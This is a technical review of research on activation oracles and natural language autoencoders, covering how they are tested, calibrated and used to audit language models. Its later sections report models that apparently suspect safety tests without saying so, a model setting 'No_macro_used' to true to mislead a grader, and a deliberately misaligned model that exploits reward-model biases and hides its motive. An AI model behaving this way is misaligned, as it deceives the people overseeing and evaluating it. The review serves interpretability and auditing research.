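This is a good reason to distrust low accuracy on yes-or-no questions. It may also apply to the neutral phrases, where two different scores could have led to the same answer. It is less clear whether it explains the earlier sycophancy result, because Jakkli and colleagues had already reported an AUROC. If they calculated it from plain yes-or-no answers, the default "No" would have hidden the signal there too, but they do not say in their post what they ranked. The two groups also used different sets of examples. An AUROC of 0.83 shows only that the oracle's scores contain a signal. The activations came from the model's written reasoning, so the oracle might have recovered that reasoning and judged it as any reader could.

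The second choice is how many activations to supply. In one task, the original oracle had to explain why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack, and a grader scored its answers out of 5. The average score was 1.26 with only the last token's activation, 1.54 with activations from five tokens, 1.94 with 20 and 2.10 with 50. An ordinary Qwen3-8B that read the full text did about as well as the oracle with 20 tokens, and worse than the oracle with 50.

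Jakkli and colleagues gave the oracle only a few tokens around each turn, so their 10% probably understates what it can do. A longer window also gives the oracle more text to recover, but recovering text should not be enough to outperform a copy of the same model that reads the text directly. The result is therefore some evidence that the oracle gets information from the activations beyond the words themselves. The comparison is not quite even, though, because the oracle was trained on a million examples of answering short questions about a text and the ordinary model had no such training. An average of 2.10 out of 5 is also low.

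Neither point answers the objection that the facts may come from the oracle's own knowledge, as with the censored models. One of Bauer and colleagues' new tests does resemble the experiment with neutral phrases. It gives the oracle activations from identical tokens in different contexts and checks whether the answers differ meaningfully. Their retrained oracles did considerably better on it than the original. Such a test can detect an oracle that ignores its activations, but not one that reconstructs the text from them, because the answers about 17 × 23 also changed with the context.

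### What a convincing test needs

Jakkli and colleagues recommend that every evaluation of an oracle use tasks that text inversion can't solve, and include a run with no activations. This run takes little compute and would have exposed the problem with the censored models at once. The reverse of the persona test is just as useful. In that test, the oracle should not report a fact that it has learned but the target model has not. Li and colleagues suggest a version that needs no invented people. Researchers would collect questions that two models answer differently, then check whether the oracle switches to the target model's answer when it receives the target model's activations.

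Using a different model as the reader to avoid shared knowledge has not worked so far. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, Ministral's accuracy on the six factual tests was between 0% and 20%, while Llama scored between 41% and 84% when reading its own activations.

A test also needs to measure how often the reader names a secret that isn't there. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) did this for natural language autoencoders, a newer kind of reader that learns to describe an activation well enough for a second model to rebuild it from the description. The paper looked for each model's secret word in the descriptions of every other model. Most words rarely appeared in descriptions of models with other secrets, but for one base model, "book" appeared in 40% of them. A high success rate on the "book" model is therefore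 weak evidence that the reader detected its secret.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies the same check to twelve Taboo models, which are three versions of each of four base models, trained on different secret words. The secret word appeared in only 3 of 384 transcripts, so there was almost nothing to copy, and the descriptions named another model's word at most 1.9% of the time. The paper also reports results for the prompt alone, which is identical for all three versions of a base model. If a reader names the right word for each version, it can't have got the word from the prompt's text or from a habit of guessing.

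Scoring an oracle's answers needs similar care. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether the target model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment. The researchers compare the oracle's scores for the two words instead of relying on its stated answer, and ask the question with the options in both orders in case the oracle is biased towards the last one. When an oracle fails, a probe tested on new examples can show whether the activations contained the information.

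Another precaution is to hide the question from the model that reads the activation. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), this model turns an activation into text without seeing the question that will be asked about it. A question such as "Is the model hiding information about Tiananmen?" therefore can't prompt it to supply a plausible answer, although it can still add general knowledge to its description.

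The most demanding comparison is with a model that has the same training as the oracle but receives the text instead of the activations, so training gives the oracle no advantage. Bauer and colleagues tried this once, early in their project, and the text reader performed about as well as the oracle, though they are too unsure of the result to treat it as strong evidence. They point out that the text reader is a copy of the target model, so it computes much the same activations as it reads. Equal performance would mean that the oracle adds nothing for monitoring a model whose text is available, but it would not show that the oracle fails to read activations. Researchers can avoid this problem by fine-tuning the target model to hold a secret and building both readers from the original model, before fine-tuning. The text reader then cannot recompute what fine-tuning added, so any advantage the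 oracle has must come from the activations.

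## Errors, vagueness and blind spots in trained oracles

Training shapes an oracle's answers and their wording even when the answers come from the activations. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (March 2026), Jakkli and colleagues describe two problems that make the answers hard to use. One is vagueness. When they questioned the oracle at 77 points in 33 pieces of reasoning about geometry, physics, logic and other subjects, a language model grader classed 49.4% of the answers as vague or generic.

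In one case, the target model suspected that it had missed a constraint in a puzzle about truth-tellers and liars. The oracle answered that the model was uncertain "whether the logical deductions are consistent with the given conditions". That is true of almost anyone working on a logic puzzle, so the answer is hard to disprove and an auditor learns very little from it.

Other answers were specific and false. While the target model was working out how many ice cubes were left in a frying pan, the oracle answered that the model lacked information about the number of fish caught on the first day and was considering how many eggs two hens had laid. When the problem was about arranging plates in a circle, the oracle answered that the model was considering arrangements of the letters in "BANANA". Both problems involve counting arrangements with repeated items, and "BANANA" is a standard textbook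 example. The oracle may have identified the type of problem from the activations and supplied a familiar example of it.

### How training rewards guessing

If the activations don't contain the answers to an oracle's training questions, the oracle learns to guess. Suppose some training examples ask about the assistant's tone, but their activations reveal nothing about it. The expected answer is "formal" in 50% of these examples, "friendly" in 30% and "sarcastic" in 20%. The oracle minimises its average loss by giving the three answers those probabilities. If it then writes the most probable answer, it will always answer "formal" in such cases, in the same words it would use if it had read the tone from the activations. "I can't tell" gets no probability because it is never the expected answer.

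Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues make this criticism of the system-prompt questions in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (June 2026). A typical example gives the target model a complicated prompt and then asks the oracle about one detail of it. They think the activations often don't contain the detail in a form the oracle can retrieve, so the oracle can only reconstruct text or guess. Karvonen and colleagues may have made this worse by supplying only one to three activations in half of these examples, because so few activations are less likely to contain the answer.

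Bauer and colleagues therefore created new questions whose answers should be contained in the activations but not revealed by the nearby text. They asked a stronger language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to split a piece of the target model's written reasoning in two. It then wrote a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the activations from that part. The oracle receives activations only from the first part.

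This doesn't guarantee that the questions are answerable. Sonnet sees only the text, so it can only estimate what the activations contain. The target model also samples its words partly at random, and at the split it may not yet have determined what comes next. Some of the new questions may therefore still reward guessing.

### What the new recipe improved

Bauer and colleagues built AObench, a set of eleven tests, to measure progress. Some measure what an oracle can find out, such as a secret word, the numbers in an equation, or the answer a model would give if someone interrupted its reasoning. Others measure whether the oracle's answers are specific, whether it invents details, and whether it at least gets the subject right. The overall score is adjusted for chance.

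They changed four parts of the original training recipe and gave every version the same amount of training, 50 million tokens.

| Change | Gain in AObench score |
|---|---|
| New questions about the target model's reasoning, replacing those about system prompts | 0.066 |
| Context prediction on text that the target model wrote itself | 0.030 |
| Activations from layer 22 instead of layer 18 (of 36) | 0.025 |
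| Activations from layers 21 to 25 together | 0.05 |
| Injection at twice the strength | small |

Stronger injection changes the formula for adding an activation v to the oracle's own activation h:

h′ = h + 2|h| · v/|v|

With h = (3, 4) and v = (0, 10), the original formula gives (3, 9) and the new one gives (3, 14). Bauer and colleagues suggest that one token rarely determines a language model's whole answer, and that a stronger signal helps overcome this. The overall score hardly changed, but the score for avoiding hallucinations rose from 79% to 85%.

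Together, the changes raised the AObench score from 0.244 to 0.435, more than the sum of their separate gains. Using several layers is of uncertain value, because according to the workshop abstract of the same research, doing so reduced training loss without substantially improving results on later tests.

Bauer and colleagues nevertheless call the gains in capability "marginal" and the gains in ease of use substantial. This is consistent with a much higher overall score, because an oracle can score higher on several of the tests by answering better without finding out more. On the test of how specific the answers are, the score rose from 0.076 to 0.205, a large improvement on a very poor result. Hallucinations at first became more common with the new questions, probably because an oracle that makes more specific claims has more chances to be wrong. Later changes reduced them, and Bauer and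 colleagues report that the hallucination score, where higher is better, improved overall from 68.8% to 84.6%.

The benchmark may also somewhat favour the new recipe, because the same people designed the benchmark and the training, and both rely heavily on the target model's written reasoning. They warn that the language models grading open-ended answers are unreliable and that some results depend on the wording of the question. But scores improved on most of the individual tests, and the recipes ranked in the same order when the designers repeated the training with different random seeds.

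Other attempts at improvement were less successful. Oracles that Bauer and colleagues trained for particular tasks often matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. Training on preferences between pairs of answers was unstable and often made the oracle give nearly the same answer to everything. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers for being specific, useful and not obviously wrong, improved some results and worsened others. The researchers thought the main obstacle was finding a language model that could reliably tell good answers from bad ones. Supplying more activations was simpler, and it reduced hallucinations roughly in proportion to the number of token positions the oracle received.

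### Agreement between repeated answers

An auditor can also discard inconsistent answers without changing the oracle. Bauer and colleagues asked the oracle for the same secret word ten times, with some randomness in its wording, and kept an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. This filter raised the share of answers that were correct from 46.6% to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of the questions answered.

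| Per 1,000 questions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 466 | 534 | 0 |
| With the filter | 183 | 11 | 806 |

The filter removes about 523 wrong answers, but also 283 right ones. It is strict: an oracle that names the right word half the time on a given question has only about a 5% chance of doing so in at least eight of ten attempts. If it names the word 90% of the time, the chance is 93%.

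An oracle can give the same answer repeatedly and still be wrong. In Jakkli and colleagues' arithmetic test, the oracle answered "10" for almost every problem, so ten attempts would probably have agreed on the wrong number. Vague answers may also pass an agreement check easily, since "The model is uncertain about its calculations" fits most mathematical reasoning. The 94.3% figure for secret words may therefore not hold for open-ended questions.

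Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals*, tested whether agreement among an oracle's repeated answers can serve as the probability that the answer is correct. They used four oracles, twenty secret words and 6,000 questions per oracle, and asked each question twenty times. If fifteen of the twenty answers agree, the confidence is 75%, and for a well-calibrated oracle about 75% of such answers would be correct.

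At a standard setting for randomness, confidence differed from accuracy by an average of 6 to 18 percentage points, depending on the oracle. Adjusting the setting reduced the gap, and five secret words with known answers were enough to choose it well. Correct answers also tended to have higher agreement than wrong ones (AUROC 0.72 to 0.89), so an auditor without any known secrets could still use agreement to decide which answers to check first.

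The oracles' stated confidence did not reliably separate right answers from wrong ones. The Gemma 2 oracle reported 100% almost every time, and the Qwen3.6 oracle reported higher confidence on average when it was wrong. For a model whose secret word was "blue", the oracle reported 100% for both a correct answer and a wrong one, while their agreement scores were 75% and 10% respectively.

The four oracles wrote the correct word between 22% and 43% of the time. When Torrielli and colleagues instead compared the probabilities each oracle gave to the twenty possible words, the most probable word was correct 53% to 65% of the time. Nearly all the wrong written answers contained none of the twenty words, and many were generic words like "secret" or "password". If an oracle gives "secret" a probability of 0.4, "leaf" 0.3 and every other word less, it will write "secret" even though "leaf" is its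 best guess among the real candidates. This comparison requires a list of possible answers, which an auditor doesn't have when the goal is unknown.

### An oracle that learns not to report a word

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (July 2026), Bersia and Gaintseva found that training an oracle on activations from the model being audited can make the oracle worse at reporting that model's secret, although auditors might expect such training to help.

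The target models were twenty copies of Qwen3-8B, each fine-tuned to keep one of five words secret: "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book". Cooperative models were trained to give hints without saying the word, while strict models were also trained to refuse attempts to extract it. For each word and each kind of secrecy, one model was trained only on data about the secret and another on an equal mixture of that data and ordinary conversation.

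Bersia and Gaintseva then trained several oracles on the same tasks, changing only the model that supplied the activations. The base oracle learned from the original Qwen, which has no secret, and the others learned from models with secret words. When the target model's secret word is "leaf", the "own" oracle is the one trained on a "leaf" model, and the "cross" oracles were trained on models with other secret words.

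They collected activations from the target model's replies in five situations and asked each oracle for the secret word. The table gives the percentage of answers that named the exact word, averaged over the five words, for cooperative models trained only on data about their secret.

| What the target model was doing | Base oracle | Cross oracles | Own oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving a hint | 94 | 71 | 35 |
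| Responding to a demand for the word | 74 | 50 | 18 |
| Responding to a request to think of the word silently | 82 | 51 | 18 |
| Giving a fixed neutral reply, such as "I understand." | 68 | 4 | under 1 |
| Answering an unrelated question | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scores of 94%, 71% and 35% are for hints alone, according to the paper's detailed results, although Bersia and Gaintseva present them as averages over all the situations. If near misses such as "tree" for "leaf" also count, the scores for the three types of oracle are 99%, 86% and 51%.

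The drop includes 23 points from training the oracle on any model with a secret, even a different word, and another 36 from training it on a model with the same secret. Only those 36 points reflect a blind spot for a particular word. With the fixed neutral replies, almost all of the drop was general, since the cross oracles also failed.

The blind spot was also much smaller in the other conditions. When half the target models' training data was ordinary conversation, the base oracle scored 78% on hints from cooperative models, the cross oracles 73% and the own oracle 66%. For strict models trained only on data about the secret, the scores were 44%, 39% and 37%. The blind spot is therefore largest in models with unusually narrow training, which also leaves unusually clear traces in the activations.

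A test with two secrets supports the idea that the blind spot is in the oracle rather than the target model. Bersia and Gaintseva trained a model to keep both "leaf" and "moon" secret. When this model gave hints, the base oracle gave "leaf" an average probability of 0.060 and "moon" 0.320. The oracle trained on a "leaf" model gave 0.011 and 0.239, about 80% lower for "leaf" and 25% lower for "moon". The oracle trained on a "moon" model lowered "moon" to 0.143 and raised "leaf" slightly, to 0.069.

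### Where the word is lost

An oracle might fail to name a word because it doesn't get the word from the activations, or because something in the oracle keeps the word out of its answer. Bersia and Gaintseva argue for the second explanation with three kinds of evidence.

They first trained linear probes on the oracle's own activations to identify which of the five words the target model was hiding. In the late layers of the "leaf" oracle, after hints, the probe was right 93% of the time, compared with 94% for the base oracle and 20% for guessing. The word therefore seemed about as decodable in an oracle with a blind spot as in one without.

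They then applied the logit lens to the same activations to see how highly the oracle ranked the secret word among the roughly 152,000 tokens in its vocabulary. For cooperative "leaf" models giving hints, the median rank of "leaf" was 3 in the base oracle, 68 in the "moon" oracle and 8,788 in the "leaf" oracle. The gap was small in the early layers and grew sharply in the later ones.

Finally, they removed the oracle's fine-tuning from six layers at a time. Removing it from layers 18 to 23 raised the probability of the secret word by a factor of 1.5 to 3 in all five oracles. For "leaf", the probability rose from 0.14 to 0.29, still well below the base oracle's 0.63. Removing the fine-tuning from the first six layers reduced the probability almost to zero, presumably because the oracle could no longer do its basic task.

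The last experiment is the strongest of the three, because removing part of the oracle's fine-tuning could not bring back information that had never entered the oracle. The probe results are less conclusive. The probes used activations averaged over the oracle's written answer, so if the oracle regularly wrote "tree" for "leaf" models, a probe could recognise those models from the wrong answer. This test also had only two target models per word, and both appeared in the training and test data, so the probe may have learned to recognise the individual models. Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge this second problem for similar probes on the target models.

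They conclude that training changes how the oracle turns its internal representation into words, though they have not identified the exact computation. A likely reason is that a trace of the word is present throughout the training activations but almost never helps with the training questions. The expected answers are the same for every oracle, whatever the target model's secret is, so an oracle can learn to ignore the constant trace without doing worse in training, and may answer the other questions better.

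The oracle's confidence doesn't reliably reveal the problem. In one set of hints about "leaf", the "leaf" oracle gave its top answer an average probability of 0.86, slightly more than the base oracle's 0.80, but gave "leaf" only 0.28. The oracle might therefore give the same wrong word when asked repeatedly.

Other oracles may behave differently, because these results come from one 8-billion-parameter model and five common nouns. Bersia and Gaintseva also describe a method that differs from the original recipe. They inject activations at the oracle's layer 18 instead of layer 1 and do not mention rescaling them.

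The result still matters for audits because Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on models that did not yet have the secret. An auditor can do this only if an earlier version of the model exists without the trait. If a model acquired a hidden goal during its main training, an oracle built from the finished model would be in the same position as the own oracle. Bauer and colleagues propose training oracles directly on activations from fine-tuned models to make the oracles better at comparing models. That training would need to include questions about what fine-tuning added, or the oracles might learn to ignore it.

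### Stated, decodable and reportable

Bersia and Gaintseva's models show that a probe can decode a secret word from a target model's activations even when the model doesn't state it and an oracle fails to report it. The strict models trained only on data about their secret never stated the word when a user demanded it, and they refused more than 90% of the time. A probe on their activations identified the word almost perfectly, though it may partly have been identifying the models themselves. The base oracle never named the word.

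Cooperative models giving hints stated the word about 1% of the time. The probe was again almost perfect, but the base oracle named the word 94% of the time. An oracle's failure to report a secret is therefore weak evidence that the model has none, since even a working oracle may be unable to report something a probe can find.

### Why secret-word scores differ so much

Published scores for finding secret words range from 21% to over 90%, although all the oracles share the same basic design. The table shows how much the conditions differ.

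| Test | Target model | Source of the activations | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | A prompt demanding the word | 21 |
| Torrielli and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | Last ten tokens of a prompt such as "Hint me" | 22 |
| Torrielli and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Last ten tokens of a prompt such as "Hint me" | 41 |
| Bersia and Gaintseva | Qwen3-8B, cooperative | A fixed neutral reply | 68 |
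| Bersia and Gaintseva | Qwen3-8B, cooperative | The model's hint | 94 |

The two results from Torrielli and colleagues show that accuracy depends on the target model even when the prompts are the same. It also depends on the layer. In their check of Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy was 6% with activations from halfway through the model and 41% with activations from three-quarters of the way through, though the full test at the deeper layer gave only 23%. For three of their four oracles, they chose the best of the three layers, which requires knowing the secret words. Accuracy also varied about tenfold between the easiest and hardest words.

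The highest score depends on the text of the hints. Torrielli and colleagues took activations before the model replied, while Bersia and Gaintseva took them from the reply. Any competent reader could guess "leaf" from a hint about something that grows on trees and falls in autumn, so an oracle that reconstructed the hint could do the same. The neutral reply contains no clue, so 68% is the better measure of what the oracle reads from the activations alone. But that figure comes from models trained only on their secret, whereas nine-tenths of the training data for the models behind the 21% was ordinary conversation.

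## Observations of deployed models, where the true answer is unknown

Researchers know the true answer when they have planted a secret in a model, but not when they study a model built for real use. If such a model's activations seem to show that it suspects it is being tested, researchers can only look for corroborating evidence. They can work out what else should be true if the reading is correct, then check that by another method, such as rewording the prompt, altering the activations or searching the training data.

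The demand for such readings comes partly from the limits of written reasoning, which developers monitor for signs of bad behaviour. Neel Nanda, one of the researchers who tested oracles on neutral phrases, explains the problem in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of reviews that Anthropic invited. A model can carry out many more steps in sequence if it writes out intermediate results, so it tends to do this on hard tasks. But larger models can do more computation before each token, so they might never write out the most worrying steps. Nanda does not think monitoring written reasoning will work forever.

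### From activation to text and back

An activation oracle learns from questions with known answers. Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, mostly do without them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the target model, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. The verbalizer receives one activation in place of a token in a fixed prompt and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor sees only the explanation and has to produce the original activation. Training reduces the reconstruction error

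L = average of |h − r(z)|²

where h is the activation, scaled to length 1, z is the explanation and r(z) is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns from this error directly. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement: in the versions for open models, it writes several explanations of each activation, and training makes those with smaller errors more likely.

The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained, 1 − L/V, where L is the reconstruction error and V is the error from guessing the average activation every time. If V is 0.50 and L is 0.15, the fraction is 0.70. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average, and a score of 1 means it is perfect.

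Untrained copies of the target model produce nonsense, because the verbalizer has never received a deep-layer activation as input. Fraser-Taliante and colleagues therefore began with a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 read fragments of text and listed the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse. This usually gave a fraction of 0.3–0.4, and the main training raised it to 0.6–0.8. Claude saw only the text, so the summaries are guesses about what a model might represent, and the researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

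After the warm start, the activation itself serves as the correct answer. Researchers can always compute it, and it depends on the target model, unlike the expected answers in an oracle's training. The verbalizer is also given no question that could prompt it to guess.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues credit Chalnev with independently developing nearly the same method, under the name cycle-consistent activation oracles. Chalnev's warm start uses questions about system prompts and predicting surrounding tokens, as in an ordinary oracle's training, rather than summaries by Claude. The main training then converts activations to text and back, as in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method.

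The new method takes a lot of compute. Training the pair for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, or about 580 processor-hours, compared with 90 on a newer processor for Karvonen and colleagues' oracle for the much larger Llama 70B. The method also writes hundreds of tokens about every activation, which makes it impractical to use on all of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, so an auditor has to choose which parts to examine. The extra training doesn't clearly produce a better oracle. Verbalizers that the researchers fine-tuned to answer questions did better than a model with no training in reading activations, but a model trained only to recover the preceding text was often as good and needed less compute.

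### Why a good reconstruction can contain false statements

The loss rewards text that helps the reconstructor, whether or not the text is true. An explanation could help by copying the target model's input, since the reconstructor is a version of the same model and would compute similar activations from it. Explanations do sometimes quote the input, but they can't copy all of it because the training texts were longer than the 500 tokens available.

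The two models could also develop a private code. The Alignment Research Center raised the same objection to rewarding a reporter for being useful to another AI system. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers began producing garbled text while their reconstruction scores rose. With the warm start and a penalty for drifting from it, the researchers found little sign of a code. Shuffling an explanation's points, paraphrasing it or translating it into French reduced the score only slightly, which suggests that the information was not in the exact wording.

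False details are the more serious problem in practice. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared the claims in explanations with the input and found that claims about a text's theme were correct more often than names and quotations. Claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average, so the effect on reconstruction is a poor test of whether any single claim is true.

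They therefore read for themes, give more weight to details that recur across several tokens, compare factual claims with the input, and look for independent evidence before relying on a conclusion. However, they could test this approach only on claims about the text. A claim about what the model suspects or intends might be wrong in a different way, and checking the text would not reveal the error.

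*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. A language model split each explanation into claims and checked them against the text the target model had read. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. For example, one text said that Jonn Hart was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation gave three other "real" names.

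Yet the same explanations were informative enough that another language model, given only an explanation, picked the text's true continuation out of ten at least 96% of the time. An explanation with the wrong name can still convey that the sentence is about a performer's real name, and that may be most of what the reader or the reconstructor needs.

A claim marked "unsupported" could still be correct, though. The warm start teaches the verbalizer to describe what might come next, but the judge saw only what came before, so it could mark a correct prediction as unsupported. It could also reject a correct report of something the target model inferred but the text did not state. The high percentages are strong evidence against quoting single claims from an explanation, but they don't measure how often explanations misreport the model's internal state.

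The two groups also report different effects of training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims and writing faults both increased as reconstruction improved. Differences in the models and in the definitions of an error could explain the disagreement. Neither result suggests that more training will make the explanations true.

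Lek and colleagues identify a further weakness in the loss. For two vectors of length 1, |h − u|² equals 2 − 2h·u, so if an explanation is compatible with several activations whose average is μ, the best single guess has an average error of 2 − 2|μ|. Suppose four activations are equally likely: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). An explanation that rules out the last two is informative, but the average of the remaining two is still (0, 0) and the error is still 2, so the loss does not reward the verbalizer for writing it.

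Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and trains it to remove the noise. A noisy copy such as (0.6, 0.5) could have come from (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the explanation now helps by ruling out (0, 1). On the three models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth in unsupported claims. The method still rewards text for predicting an activation, and Lek and colleagues accept that it may still reward false wording. Lin and Chanin, who host several of the autoencoders for public use, asked in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) for reliability tests that are hard to game.

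### Tracing a fault to the training data

The most convincing use of the method so far began when early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the explanations for one such conversation and found references to Russian long before the model wrote any, and even before the word "vodka" in the user's message, which might otherwise have explained them. When they changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

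They then examined five conversations, in each of which the model switched to a different language. In all five, the explanations repeatedly mentioned the language the model would later use and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. The model seemed to treat slight cues as evidence of the user's native language. The researchers guessed that it had learned this from faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

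Here the reading led to a prediction about something outside the model, which people could check without trusting any explanation. The discovery does not prove that those examples caused the behaviour, and training a version of the model without them would test this more directly. An engineer might also have suspected bad data from the behaviour alone, although the explanations pointed to a specific fault.

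In another case from the same audit, the user asked Claude to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that Claude had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that result. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output, supported part of this reading. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, and it influenced the answer more than the tool's result did.

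The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Claude gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. The attribution graph supports the account of where 491 came from, but it does not establish whether "deception" is the right description.

### Editing an explanation

Researchers can also test a reading by changing it and observing the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ends with the words "grab it". At the line break, the explanation repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, and the model normally ended the next line with that word. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation. They had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, calculated the difference Δ between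 them, and added it to the model's activation h at the line break:

h′ = h + α|h| · Δ/|Δ|

α sets the strength. When the strength was high enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the change worked cleanly only about half the time, and some of the other lines made little sense. Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, although it consistently worked on Claude Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier research had located the rhyme plan.

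The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the added vector may have just made the model more likely to write that word. A second experiment avoids this problem because its edit did not mention the answer. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and added the resulting vector at one token of the prompt. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector.

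This is better evidence that the explanation described something the model was using. However, the behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. Editing also tests only the edited part of an explanation. The rabbit explanation quoted a line about a white jacket that was not in the prompt, and successfully changing the rhyme does not confirm that detail.

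### Signs that a model suspects a test

Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves well only because it recognises them. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that the engineer is having an affair, which it could use as blackmail. In the transcript that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail the engineer, and it did not mention a test in its written reasoning. However, an explanation of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

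The researchers measured such signs by having a language model check explanations of 50 random tokens from each response for references to being tested. They flagged a transcript if at least one explanation was judged to contain such a reference. Two of the researchers checked 186 of the language model's judgements and agreed with 97% of them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the method flagged 16% of transcripts in a test of destructive coding, although Claude never voiced suspicion there. It also flagged 26% of transcripts from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1% of ordinary conversations whose users had agreed to their use in training.

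The method also flagged two of 50 internal coding sessions (4%), both about designing tests. The researchers treated 5% as roughly the noise level and found higher rates on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in writing.

The percentages are hard to interpret because the method flags a transcript if at least one of 50 explanations mentions a test. If one explanation in 1,000 wrongly mentioned a test, and such errors were independent, the method would flag about 5% of transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). An error rate of six in 1,000 would raise that to 26%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the percentages are a poor measure of how strongly a model suspects a test, and use them only for comparisons. The method can also miss cases. On the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which the model wrote that it suspected a test,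 and even explanations of tokens next to those statements did not mention one.

Since nobody knows what the model believed, the researchers changed conditions that should affect its suspicion that it was being tested. They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic, for example by turning a formal chemistry question into a casual request from someone in a laboratory. The rate of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several differences were within the noise. The researchers also added or subtracted a vector associated with statements that the model was being tested. Adding it raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate.

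These results fit the claim that the model suspected a test, but the verbalizer could instead have recognised the test itself, using details of the prompt recovered from an activation. It began as a copy of Opus 4.6 and can presumably recognise a test as well as Opus can. If it did so here, a more realistic prompt would mislead it in the same way. The same ambiguity arose with the censored Qwen models, where the oracle already had the information that the target model was withholding. Adding a vector avoids relying on changes to the prompt, but the explanations may then simply describe the added vector.

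Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reply that the verbalizer receives only one activation. They suspect this makes it less able to draw new conclusions than the model would be if shown the whole transcript and asked whether it was a test. The model might also answer dishonestly, while the verbalizer's training rewards it for describing the activation fully. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither has been tested directly. One could adapt Jakkli and colleagues' neutral-phrase experiment by taking activations from identical words in a real conversation and in a test.

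A similar doubt applies to an example from the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on its tests of that model. During training, the model had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The explanations described this as an attempt to mislead the grader, which the model did not mention in its output. That may well be correct, but a person who read the script would suspect the same thing, and a verbalizer that recovered the script from the activations might produce the same explanation.

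### Finding a hidden motive without the training data

Anthropic also tried the method on a deliberately misaligned model, for which the answer is known. The model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained for the auditing game that Marks and colleagues introduced. It was first trained on invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, and then to exploit 47 of them, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal why. An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases. Anthropic reports that the agent succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with the autoencoder but no access to the training data. Without the autoencoder, it succeeded in under 3%, even with other interpretability tools.

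In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate and read explanations that labelled it as a known reward-model bias. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had trained the autoencoder on general text that did not include the invented documents, but it started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained information from them. Once the verbalizer identified a bias, it could have produced the explanations from that information. This hardly matters for auditing, because the agent still learned something true about the model, but it would matter to someone who wanted to know whether the model's activations represented the Oxford study while it wrote the recipe.

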